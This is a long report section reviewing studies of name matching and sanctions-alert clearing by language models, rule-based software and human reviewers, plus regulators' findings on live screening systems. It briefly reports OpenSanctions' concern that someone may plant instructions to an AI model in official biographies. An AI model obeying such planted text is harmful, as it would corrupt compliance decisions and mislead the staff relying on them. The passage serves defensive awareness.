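The study reports three measures. Precision is the share of the pairs a method calls matches that really are matches. Recall is another name for the detection rate, the share of true matches found. F1 combines them:

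F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The rule-based program's precision of 84.5% and recall of 99.4% give an F1 of 91.3%.

The table shows results for models given no worked examples. The last two columns are calculated from Smith and colleagues' results.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed, per 1,000 true matches | Wrongly matched, per 1,000 non-matches |
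|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 84.5% | 99.4% | 91.3% | 6 | about 620 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 9 | about 40 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 13 | about 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 7 | about 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% | 80 | about 25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.8% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 6 | about 490 |

GPT-4o had the best F1, but the rules missed fewer true matches than any of the leading models. Only Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, did as well on that measure, and it wrongly matched about half of the non-matches. Claude Opus 4.5 missed about 14 times as many true matches as the rules did, although its F1 was four points higher. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but for a bank under strict liability, a missed match is a greater risk than a false one. A bank that chose its software by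 F1 could let more listed people through.

Some of the rules' recall comes from a very low threshold. OpenSanctions wants its analysts to see almost every possible match, so the program counted any pair that scored above 0.15 out of 1 as a match. It therefore also matched about six in ten of the pairs that analysts had judged to be different. No sensible threshold would have separated the two men called Khalid Mehmood, whose pair scored 0.98. Other details in their records do separate them, and under the standard prompt the language models had to look for such contradictions and answer "same" if they found none. But some models treated dates one day apart as proof of two different people, when a clerk had probably made a typing error. The models' other main failure was on names in different scripts.

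The mix of pairs in the dataset also affects the scores. A third of the pairs (33.6%) are not records of people or companies. Most of these link a politician to an office, and the software merges them automatically once an analyst has merged the two politicians, so they are all matches. Over the whole dataset, 76.9% of pairs are matches, so a program that always answered "same" would get an F1 of 87.0%, only four points below the rules' score.

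Smith and colleagues argue that the automatic pairs raise every method's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged, but the size of the gaps between methods could still change. If every method got all the automatic pairs right, F1 on the remaining pairs would be about 86% for the rules and 98% for GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.5's recall would drop to about 86%.

The dataset is also a weak test of matching across scripts. Only 3.83% of the pairs cross scripts, so a method could get all of them wrong and still be right on the other 96%. GPT-5.2 Pro judged 800 pairs, of which perhaps 30 crossed scripts. Most of the source data is public, so some models may have seen the records in training. A payment message also usually contains far less information than these records.

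OpenSanctions now uses language models to merge duplicate records in its database. According to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), one model proposes a decision on each pair of records and a second looks for evidence against it. If they disagree, a person decides. For example, the first model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician that matched on the name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity. The second flagged that one record listed him as a delegate for Ningxia and the other for Gansu, although delegates represent a single province. In another case, the older software gave a match score of 0.97 to two Austrian records whose job titles differed only in the village, Schlins or Schruns, and the language model correctly kept them apart. Models have also made odd mistakes, such as treating it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

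### The same people in Devanagari and Malayalam script

Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, measured how much the script itself matters by asking the same question about the same people and changing only the script. They collected 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each pair belonging to one person. Every name had a known spelling both in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. For comparison, they matched each person with someone else, nearly always of the same occupation. Lady Gaga, for example, was matched with Reese Witherspoon. They then asked small language models whether the two names belonged to the same person, using three wordings of the question and swapping the answer letters so that a preference for "A" could not help.

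The table shows the share of right answers when the researchers asked in Marathi.

| Model | Same person, Latin letters | Same person, Devanagari | Different people, Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 8.5% | 99.8% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 40.1% | 14.3% | 99.2% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 82.0% | 75.2% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 96.6% | 91.8% | 25.2% |

Qwen2.5-7B rejected more than 90% of true pairs in Devanagari. Gemma's high score on true pairs means little, because it also accepted three-quarters of the false ones. Sarvam-M, which its developer adapted for Indian languages, had a much smaller gap between scripts, but with Marathi questions it accepted a third of the false pairs. With English questions, it recognised 82.7% of the true pairs in Devanagari and accepted under 3% of the false ones. The language of the question can matter as much as the script of the names.

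The researchers repeated the test on Qwen with the names of 374 of the same people, written in Malayalam, a script from southern India. Qwen recognised 48.8% of the true pairs in Latin letters and 5.3% in Malayalam.

Qwen's scores contained useful information even when its answers were wrong. It answers according to the margin by which its score for "yes" exceeds its score for "no". In Malayalam, this margin was larger for a randomly chosen true pair than for a randomly chosen false pair 92.5% of the time, so Qwen ranked the pairs well. But it answered "no" to nearly all of them because its cutoff was in the wrong place.

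Gopal and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a constant to the margin, which has the same effect as lowering a threshold. They chose the constant on one set of Devanagari pairs and tested it on the names of another 120 people, averaging the answers to all six versions of the question. The share of true pairs that Qwen recognised rose from 5.8% to 80.8%, while the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 0.8% to 5.0%. Averaged over true and false pairs, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 87.9%.

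A 5% error rate on different people is high for screening, and would give the invented bank 50,000 false alerts. A far simpler classifier, which used only five measures of spelling similarity, did better on this test, averaging 93.3%. It did well because the researchers had matched the false pairs by occupation, and their names usually looked nothing alike. When the researchers rebuilt the false pairs with more similar names, this classifier dropped to 79.6%, while one that read Qwen's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the question, reached 90.8%. Qwen's activations therefore contained information about these pairs beyond spelling, though its answers reflected that information poorly.

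Automatically converting the names to Latin letters did not reliably help. The five schemes Gopal and colleagues tried produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of the names. Replacing each name with its usual Latin spelling brought the model's results back to the level seen with Latin-script names. Screening software that transliterates a payee's name before passing it to a model could therefore miss much of this improvement.

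The test was harder than screening in one respect, because every pair joins a person's main name to an alias, and the aliases include at least 176 birth names, 13 pseudonyms and 8 nicknames. Matching Lady Gaga to her birth name, Stefani Germanotta, requires knowing that they are the same person, which a bank would normally learn from the aliases in a list entry. This helps explain the poor results even in Latin letters, but not the gap between scripts. Among 154 pairs whose names were more than 80% similar in Latin letters, Qwen recognised 32.1% in Latin and 10.8% in Devanagari. The models are small, at 2 to 24 billion parameters, so the exact rates probably do not apply to the leading commercial models.

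### Indian, Chinese, Arabic and African names

Training on local names can make a small model much better at matching them. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) used pairs of Indian names from identity checks at the fantasy sports company Dream11. They first trained Llama 3 8B to split about 10,000 names into first, middle and last parts, then trained it on labelled pairs such as Subham and Shubham (the same name) and Vipin and Bipin (different names). On 50,000 other pairs, its F1 score was 0.994, compared with 0.839 for the same model without this training, 0.911 for GPT-4o and 0.726 for edit distance.

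These scores are inflated because most of the test pairs were matches. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply a share of about 80%, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 0.89. GPT-4o did little better than that, and edit distance did worse. The trained model's precision of 99.95% is still impressive. It answers 99% of requests within 120 milliseconds and can handle 10,000 requests a minute, so a bank that runs its own small model could avoid much of the delay that Allen and Hatfield measured. However, the names were in Latin letters, and the company tested its own product on private data.

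Chinese and Korean names are hard to match for a different reason: they tend to be shorter and to draw on fewer surnames. One wrong letter lowers edit similarity to 83% for LI WEI, but only to 94% for a 16-character name. In *FairNM*, Liu and Frasincar therefore trained a small neural network for short names and gave common names less weight. The weighting lowered the similarity score between two Koreans called Ho-young Lee and Hyun-Jun Lee from 0.68 to 0.53. Liu and Frasincar collected 260,150 names from Wikipedia and tested 3,000 from each of 12 language groups, with artificial typing errors and swapped words. Both changes narrowed the gaps in precision and recall between language groups. *FairNM* did not test language models or compare names across scripts.

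The evidence on Arabic is mostly indirect. In *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (2025), GPT-4o was given proper nouns in Arabic script with their English forms, and it restored the missing vowels correctly 73% of the time. Restoring vowels is a related but different task from matching names, and GPT-4o is no longer a recent model. *FairNM* includes names from Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, but in Latin letters. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) covers Turkish spellings, but it belongs with the experiments on clearing alerts.

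The largest gap is in the coverage of African names. *FairNM* has no group from sub-Saharan Africa, and Smith and colleagues do not list the script used for Amharic, Ethiopia's main official language, among those in their data. A bank can learn little from an error rate measured on French or Indian names about how often its software would wrongly flag customers in Lagos or Addis Ababa.

The candidate search can also fail across scripts. *Symphonym* (Gadd, 2026) built embeddings that put similar-sounding place names from 36 writing systems close together. A fault in the training data gave Chinese characters their Japanese pronunciations. The first version also let 70.5% of random anagrams through as candidates, because it was not sensitive enough to the order of the sounds. The corrected version reduced this to 5.0% and was better at finding true matches, but slightly worse at separating them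 from false ones.

*When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested the most recent commercial models in these experiments, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, along with the small open model Qwen3-8B. The test used names of people from the medieval Mongol world, which survive in several languages and scripts. Models could answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". On 316 pairs of names with no other information, the four commercial models chose "ambiguous" between 64% and 96% of the time. When they chose "same" or "different", they were right at least 96.5% of the time. Qwen3-8B always decided and was right only 67% of the time. Edit distance was right 53% of the time, or 60% when the names were first converted to Latin letters.

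Chen and Zhang then added passages about each person from historical sources, for the 108 pairs that had them. The four commercial models were right on 99% to 100% of these pairs. Five pairs in the test were different people with identical names. With only the names, the five models got none of the 25 decisions right, though the scoring counted "ambiguous", a sensible answer for identical names, as wrong. With the passages, they got 24 right and answered "ambiguous" once. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the passages alone (94%) than with both passages and names (88%), because similar names led it to merge people it had otherwise told apart. The models may know these historical figures from training, and most payees have no passages written about them.

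### Why the results on missed matches conflict

Allen and Hatfield's models found more true matches than the older methods, while most of Smith and colleagues' models found fewer. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. The Federal Reserve test used thresholds of 80 to 95, at which older methods miss many true matches, whereas the OpenSanctions program used a very low one. A bank could match the detection rate of the OpenSanctions rules by lowering its own threshold, but it would then have to review many more false alerts. The 11% gain in detection therefore depends on how strictly the bank had set its old software. Liu and Frasincar's comparison is fairer for screening because they require every method to find more than 98% of true matches before comparing the results.

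The models also did better with familiar scripts and spellings, performing best on company names in Western European languages and worst on names in Devanagari and Malayalam. The results on Indian names in Latin letters suggest that training on local data could close much of the gap, but none of these studies tested this on pairs that cross scripts. The three main studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may make fewer errors. Until someone measures their error rates, a model's "no match" on a name in another script is weak grounds for letting a payment through.

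The amount of information about each person may matter more than the choice of model. Chen and Zhang's models went from mostly undecided to almost always right when they received evidence beyond the name. With only the details in Anna's wire to Giorgi Beridze, a cautious model would probably answer "ambiguous", and the bank would still have to ask for his identity card.

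## Experiments on clearing alerts with language models and human reviewers

The models in the matching tests mostly had to decide whether "same person" or "different people" was more likely. A reviewer who receives the alert about Giorgi Beridze may clear it only on clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person. Otherwise the reviewer has to escalate it, even if the two are probably different people, because a wrong clearance can expose the bank to a penalty under strict liability, which is much worse than the time lost to a needless escalation.

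### A test under a written bank policy

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Mehmet Murat Huyut, of the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk and İstanbul Bilgi University, tested language models on this task. Huyut preregistered the study, writing down the hypotheses and statistical tests before seeing any results.

The models worked under a 291-word bank policy that allows an alert to be cleared only if the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date in the list entry, or the customer's name is a different name from every listed name and alias. A swapped day and month, a year that is off by one or a single wrong digit in the day does not count as a conflict. A change in spelling, transliteration or word order does not make a different name, nor does a missing middle name. A difference in nationality alone is never enough to clear an alert. The policy would require escalating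 Anna's wire, because Beridze's name nearly matches the listed one and the wire gives no date of birth.

Huyut built 12,200 invented customers from the UK and EU sanctions lists of 4 November 2026, using the 7,103 entries for people with at least one date of birth and one name in Latin letters. Of these customers, 1,200 represented listed people. Their names appeared in six forms, such as a Turkish spelling (Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman) or a version with typing errors. Half had a date of birth that agreed with the list, and half had a minor discrepancy of the kind the policy tolerates.

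The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some had a listed person's name but a date of birth at least five years away. Others had a listed person's date of birth and a different but similar-looking surname. The rest represented the general population, with common Turkish names or names made by recombining names from the lists.

### What the name search missed

Ordinary software raised the alerts before any model saw them, using a token-set score with a threshold of 85. A second version added an embedding search, which could also compare a customer's name with listed names in their original script. The table shows how often each version raised an alert on the right entry, with 200 listed people in each row.

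| How the customer's name was written | Token-set search | With embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 100% | 100% |
| As a listed alias | 100% | 100% |
| Different word order, or a part left out | 100% | 100% |
| With one or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

The search missed nearly a third of the listed people with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. Embeddings recovered a larger share of the missed Cyrillic names, because those entries often include the original script. Across all six forms, the token-set search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people and the combined search missed 61. These totals depend on Huyut's equal mix of name forms, so the separate rows are a better guide to results at a real bank. A Turkish bank has many customers with names like those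 in the last row.

### How the models cleared the alerts

Huyut tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B, which are open-weight models that a bank can download and run on its own computers. For each alert, the model received the policy, the full list entry, and the customer's name, date of birth and nationality. It returned a judgement on the name, a judgement on the date, a decision and a reason.

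Three simple programs served as baselines. One escalated everything. Another escalated only exact matches on date of birth, and wrongly cleared the roughly half of listed people who had a minor discrepancy. The third and most useful, a date rule, applied the date part of the policy exactly and escalated everyone it could not clear that way. The table gives the results for alerts from the token-set search, and its last column leaves out 20 customers with faulty data.

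| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared | The same, without the faulty cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Date rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Gemma escalated 7 of the 1,653 innocent customers who had triggered an alert, while the date rule escalated 298. Most of the difference came from customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different surname. The models could usually clear these customers, which the date rule cannot do.

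### The error that made the safety test pass

In Huyut's main safety test, a model passed if its rate of wrongly clearing listed people was no more than 2 percentage points above the date rule's, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. All three models passed. But the date rule should not have missed anybody, because Huyut intended that no listed customer would have a conflicting date.

Huyut therefore traced the date rule's misses, and all of them came from the program that created minor discrepancies by changing one digit of the day. If the change produced day 0 or a day above 28, the program wrote 18 instead. A person listed as born on the 30th could become a customer born on the 18th, which is a conflict under the policy. This happened to 21 customers, 20 of whom raised an alert. The date rule cleared all 20, as the policy required, but the scoring counted them as misses. The models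 escalated nearly all 20, which violated the policy but counted as success.

Without these customers, the date rule missed no one and the models missed between 1.6% and 2.2%. Allowing for uncertainty, the gap could be as large as 2.5 to 3.2 points, so no model passed. Huyut reports both results but did not rerun the models on corrected data. Two faulty customers had already appeared in the pilot, where they raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut did not investigate at the time. A bank that tests a model on invented customers could run the same check by looking for errors that a rule cannot make but appears to, which would mean the test data is faulty.

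### How each model failed

DeepSeek wrongly cleared 21 listed people, and in 18 of these cases it treated a minor date discrepancy as a conflict. Smith and colleagues found the same fault in other models. Gemma wrongly cleared 17, mostly because it treated a name with reordered words or a typing error as a different name.

Qwen's failure would be the hardest to notice. In 17 of its 24 wrong clearances, it classified the name and date as compatible with the listed person but still cleared the alert. A colleague who read only the reason would find a sound analysis and could miss that the decision was wrong.

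Huyut proposes having software compare the dates, which it can do without error, while the models got the date status right in only 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts. The model would judge just the name. It could clear an alert on the name alone only if it was confident and the name was not a near-transliteration of the listed one. A simple program would also check the model's decision against its judgements to catch contradictions like Qwen's. Huyut did not test this arrangement.

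If software had decided every date, a rough estimate from the error counts is that DeepSeek would have been left with 3 of its 21 wrong clearances, Gemma with 11 of 17 and Qwen with 18 of 24. The check for contradictions would have cut Qwen's to 1. These estimates assume that the models would have judged the names as they did before. Neither change would catch the 61 to 83 listed people whom the search never found, so a bank with Huyut's results would gain more from a better search than from a better reviewer.

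The test was easier than real work in some ways. Rules generated the spelling variants, and Huyut gave every innocent customer either a clear date conflict or a different surname, apart from a few ambiguous cases that were left out of the scoring. Every customer had a full date of birth, so the results apply to customer screening and are little evidence about payments. On the other hand, Huyut switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and larger models might do better.

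### Real alerts at TikTok Pay

On real records, a model made many more mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, tested an agent called ARIA on applicants to TikTok Pay, TikTok's payment service. Software had flagged each applicant as a possible match for a person on a watchlist, and ARIA decided whether they were the same person. It reviewed 11,846 past cases in date order, of which 156 (1.3%) were true matches.

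ARIA learns from the company's compliance staff as it works. It gives a provisional answer, then answers questions about its reasoning, such as what it assumed and how well it knows the relevant policy. If it rates its confidence as moderate or low, it asks an expert. It stores the expert's answer as a dated rule and marks older conflicting rules as outdated.

He and colleagues illustrate this with an invented applicant, Siti Aishah binti Hamid, born on 12 May 1985. The watchlist includes a Malaysian politician, Aishah Hamid, born in May 1985 with no day given. The expert replies that people often shorten the name this way, and that company policy accepts a match on month and year for this class of politician. A model might have learned the naming habit in training, but it would have to be given the company's policy.

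The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the underlying model. The counts are calculated from the rates He and colleagues report.

| Questions ARIA could ask | True matches missed, of 156 | Innocent applicants wrongly matched, of 11,690 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o alone) | 46 | about 4,050 |
| 50 | 31 | about 3,330 |
| 1,000 | 17 | about 2,310 |
| 3,121 (no limit) | 9 | about 1,390 |

Asking for help cut both kinds of error, but even with no limit on questions the agent missed 9 true matches and consulted an expert on about a quarter of all cases. Most of the gain came from the experts' answers, not from how ARIA chose when to ask. An agent that asked 1,000 questions about randomly chosen cases missed 22 matches, only five more than ARIA. Letting experts explain their decisions also helped. With 100 questions, ARIA missed 26 matches when experts could give reasons and rules, and 32 when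 they could only say "match" or "no match".

A match normally prevents a person from opening an account, so if nobody had checked ARIA's decisions, the version with 1,000 questions would have turned away one innocent applicant in five. ARIA looks more practical as a filter. Staff take about 12 minutes per case, or roughly 2,400 hours for the whole set. Re-examining only the cases that the unlimited version called matches would take them about 300 hours, plus the time to answer its questions, but they would never see the nine matches it missed.

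He and colleagues report perfect scores for the human experts on both measures, most likely because the study used the experts' own decisions as the correct answers. If so, it cannot show how often the experts were wrong.

ARIA's results are much worse than those of Huyut's models, and several differences could explain this. Real applications contain missing and inconsistent details, GPT-4o is an older model, and ARIA had to learn the company's rules case by case, while Huyut's models had a short written policy. A bank using a model on its own customers would probably see results between the two.

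### Setting two models against each other

A second model can catch some of the first one's errors. OpenSanctions uses one to challenge proposed mergers of list entries, and a person settles disagreements. It instructs the models differently for each type of list. For terrorist groups, it warns them not to merge splinter groups such as the Real IRA and the Provisional IRA. For politicians, it tells them that the CIA's directory of world leaders is often out of date. OpenSanctions gives no error rates, and merging list entries is a different job from clearing alerts about customers.

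A bank that adopted the method would need to guard against the more serious error, which is clearing a listed person. Whenever the first model recommends clearing an alert, the second should look for signs that the customer is the listed person. Huyut's figures suggest that the number of reviews would be manageable. If a bank had escalated every customer flagged by either Qwen or Gemma, at most 93 innocent customers would have gone to second-level review, compared with 298 under the date rule. At most 17 listed people could have been cleared by both models, and probably fewer were, because the two failed for different reasons.

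Two models offer less protection when both read the same misleading text. OpenSanctions notes that public relations firms have edited the Wikipedia pages of politicians and billionaires, and expects someone to eventually plant instructions to an AI model in an official biography. It therefore relies mainly on government and parliamentary sources and links each fact to its source. It also has doubts about feeding a bank's internal notes to a model. Notes that leaked from the British bank Coutts in 2023 mixed insults about the politician Nigel Farage with financial facts.

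A model can also help by identifying missing information. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that supports each recommendation with cited evidence and lists the missing information that would change it. For Anna's wire, that would be Beridze's date of birth, and an investigator could then ask for that one detail at once.

### How accurate are human reviewers?

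Banks would like to compare these error rates with those of their own staff, but no published experiment appears to measure how often staff wrongly clear a sanctions alert. Waystone's *MAS paper on strengthening AML/CFT name screening practices*, a consultancy's summary of findings by Singapore's financial regulator, does mention lapses that led firms to dismiss true matches. The best evidence comes from other jobs in which people compare records or faces. The error rates there do not carry over to sanctions work, though some of the patterns probably do.

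Human reviewers disagree about which records match. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, three people checked the same 5,740 records of children in Laos for duplicates. They marked 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 records as matches. All three agreed on 3,191, so at least one of the other two disagreed with about 6% of the first reviewer's matches.

Reviewers disagree more on judgement calls. For *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a junior and a senior anti-money-laundering specialist and a language-technology researcher rated the same 28 pieces of model reasoning about suspicious transfers. The junior specialist judged that the model had correctly matched the transfers to a known laundering pattern in 27 of the 28, the senior specialist in 19 and the researcher in 15. Their agreement on this step scored 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed partly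 because they read the instructions differently, which can just as easily happen with a bank's policy.

People are also poor at noticing that two documents conflict. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), lending staff examined AI-altered loan documents. They raised a well-founded concern in 9 of 23 judgements when an account or tax number disagreed with another number in the same file, and in 5 of 78 when the disagreement was between two files. A sanctions reviewer has an easier task in one respect, because the alert shows which two records to compare.

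Experience may help human reviewers less than banks assume. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had Australian passport officers compare photos with the people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. They did no better than students, and their accuracy was unrelated to their training or years of service, although a few individuals did very well.

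### Rare matches and tired reviewers

Sanctions reviewers see hundreds of false matches for each real one, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment in which people compared pairs of faces. Participants missed 25% of the pairs that showed two different people when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up only a tenth.

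Professionals also miss rare targets. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security staff failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare. In baggage screening, detection falls when about 2% of bags contain a target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. True matches at TikTok Pay were rarer than that. The experiments in *You shall not pass* suggest that error rates rise steadily as mismatches become rarer, so laboratory studies with 10% or 20% mismatches probably understate the problem at a real checkpoint.

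In these studies, as in sanctions work, the rare case is the dangerous one. A reviewer who has correctly cleared 500 alerts in a row has learned to expect the next one to be false too. But a sanctions reviewer with a date of birth and a written policy can check a fact, whereas a face comparison rests on an impression. The effect of this expectation may therefore be smaller for alerts with full data and larger for those with only a name.

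Evidence on fatigue is weaker. Khan writes in *Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening Level 1 compliance controls* that staff who clear hundreds of poor matches per shift inevitably tire and their investigations get worse. This is plausible and fits the findings on rare targets, but it is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement.

### Whether people correct the machine

Many proposals for AI screening leave the final decision to a person, which protects against errors only if the person notices when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped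 from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

People can also distrust a machine that is right. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which were mismatches. Participants rated each pair on their own, then again after seeing the output of a face recognition system. The researchers told them the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. It made no errors on these pairs. Participants did better with its help, but none matched its perfect score because they sometimes overruled it.

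One group saw the system's similarity score and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both improved by about the same amount overall, but the second group leaned more towards "match", the common answer, and so made more errors on the rare mismatches. This lean appeared within the first 40 pairs. Those who saw the score could tell when the system's result was uncertain and adjusted their confidence. A sanctions reviewer would be in a similar position to the second group if the screen showed "clear" without the strength of the evidence.

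Explanations did not help reviewers in the closest parallel to alert review. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an experiment with working fraud analysts, who could approve a transaction, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague. All the transactions had middling risk scores, the range that the company normally sends to its analysts. According to *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), none of the three kinds of explanation improved the analysts' decisions beyond what they achieved with the model's score alone. Those explanations described a statistical fraud model. A language model's fluent prose could be more useful, but it could also be more misleading, as Qwen's sound reasons for wrong decisions suggest.

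### What staff would see, and what they would not

Using a model for first-level review would change the mix of alerts that people receive. Suppose a bank's customer screening raises 10,010 alerts, of which 10 are real matches. At Gemma's error rates, about 52 alerts would reach an investigator, and nearly one in five would be real. If the findings on rare targets apply, investigators who see real matches that often should be less likely to miss one.

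The model would clear the other 9,958 or so alerts without anyone reading them. Huyut argues that people should sample these cleared alerts rather than the escalated ones, because the cleared alerts contain the missed matches and because the EU will require human intervention in some automated decisions. But at Gemma's rates, only about one in 64,000 cleared alerts would involve a listed person, so a random sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain none. Sampling can still show that a model's reasons are sloppy or contradict its decisions. To learn how many listed people the model lets through, a bank would have to mix in test customers built from list entries, as Huyut did, and count how many the model clears.

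## What supervisors and enforcement cases found in live screening systems

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and payment firms, also tests live systems. Its in-house Sanctions Screening Tool uses planted names to check whether a firm's software flags listed people and organisations. These tests, and the notices that governments publish when they penalise a firm, are the best official evidence of how screening works in practice. They suggest that weak name matching explains only some of the failures. In other cases, the software never had the right names to compare, or it raised an alert and staff handled it badly.

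### The FCA's tests

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) covers the regulator's first round of assessments but gives no pass rates. The round included over 90 firms, among them retail banks, insurers and payment companies. Some firms had made their software so sensitive that false matches overloaded their staff, while others missed listed people after minor changes to a name. Some systems could not raise an alert for certain names on the UK list, and some of the firms could not justify the gap. Several firms did not know how their software was calibrated or when its lists changed, because they had left both to a vendor.

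The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (May 2026) draws on assessments of more than 150 firms since February 2022. When a test name matched the list exactly, 90% of alerts identified the right listed party, compared with 75% when the name had a small change, such as a different spelling. Both figures improved over the course of the testing.

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The FCA presents them as evidence of how well firms find listed people, but describes them as shares of the alerts raised. If that description is accurate, they exclude every name that raised no alert, and the share of listed people missed could be higher than 10% or 25%. The FCA also does not report how many firms took this part of the test, how it altered the names, or how often the software flagged people who were not listed.

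Even so, any failure on exact names is surprising, because ordinary software made none in Huyut's experiment. The FCA traced the failures in live systems largely to how those systems prepared names. Some excluded one-word names by default, so they would never flag a listed person with only one name. Some very long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert.

Titles also caused problems because some systems left them in the name field. In an invented example, a list entry reads MAJOR GENERAL IVAN PETROV and the customer is IVAN PETROV. Edit distance counts the 14 extra characters as errors and gives a similarity of 1 − 14/25, or 44%. A token-set score would give 100%, but removing the title before the comparison works with any method.

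The FCA found errors and omissions in lists that vendors supplied, and missing or placeholder dates of birth in customer records. A placeholder can do more harm than a blank field, because the software may treat it as a real date and count it as evidence that the customer is not the person on the list.

The FCA also asked firms how long they take to resolve alerts. About 44% resolve customer screening alerts within one working day on average, and 47% do so for payment alerts. Over a quarter take three to five days for customer alerts, and about a fifth take that long for payment alerts.

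Real matches are very rare at most firms. Among firms with automated or repeat screening, 95% had found no listed person among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none in the payments they screened. Some may have missed one, but most probably had none to find. Many of their reviewers may never have seen a real match, and people in the face-matching and baggage experiments performed worst under that condition.

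### Incomplete lists

Starling, a British online bank, compared its customers with only a small part of the sanctions list. FCA (2024) found that a configuration error dating from July 2017 had limited the comparison to the 39 of 3,088 listed people who had UK citizenship or residence. The bank discovered this in January 2023, when a review showed that the system had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. At least one listed person had opened an account. The FCA says that Starling reported several potential breaches, but does not give the number or value of forbidden payments. It fined the bank £28,959,426, which would have been £40,959,426 without a settlement, according to *UK* (2024) by the law firm Duane Morris. Only part of the fine is for the screening failure, because it also covers over 54,000 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after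 agreeing not to. Starling now screens customers daily instead of every 14 days, has replaced its payment screening software, and has had an outside firm test both systems.

The repair produced rare official figures on alert volumes. Rescreening 3.5 million customers raised about 48,000 alerts, or 14 per 1,000 customers. Rescreening 3,988,143 past payments raised 795,712 alerts, or one for every five payments. That is about twice the highest rate any firm gave the European Commission, though the rates are not strictly comparable because one payment can raise several alerts. The FCA does not report how many of the alerts were real. Judging by these figures, a working system would have flagged thousands of innocent customers. Seven months without an alert should therefore have worried somebody, but Starling kept no statistics on alert volumes.

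Screening can also fail when a list includes a sanctioned company but not the businesses it owns. Okko, a Russian streaming service, became subject to UK sanctions on 29 June 2022, when the UK listed its owner. Deutsche Bank's London branch screened Okko's name before two payments around that time, worth £635,618.75 in total. The bank's data vendor had added the owner to its list but had not recorded that it owned Okko, although several press articles had reported the sale in May. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for Deutsche Bank set the penalty at £165,000. The customer that ordered the payments was evidently Apple Distribution International, the Irish company that pays App Store developers, because OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for that company gives the same dates and amounts. Apple's subsidiary paid a £390,000 penalty. Deutsche Bank has since added more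 list vendors and supervises them more closely, and Apple's subsidiary has promised to ask Russian developers who owns them.

Some firms do not screen at all. IMG Academy, a private US school, had 89 prohibited dealings with two listed people between 2019 and 2025, mostly over tuition, and agreed to pay $1.72 million. According to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Update*, the school had their full names, which matched the list. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) gives the root cause as the school's failure to do even minimal checks on the people who signed contracts or paid.

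### Poor data and weak matching

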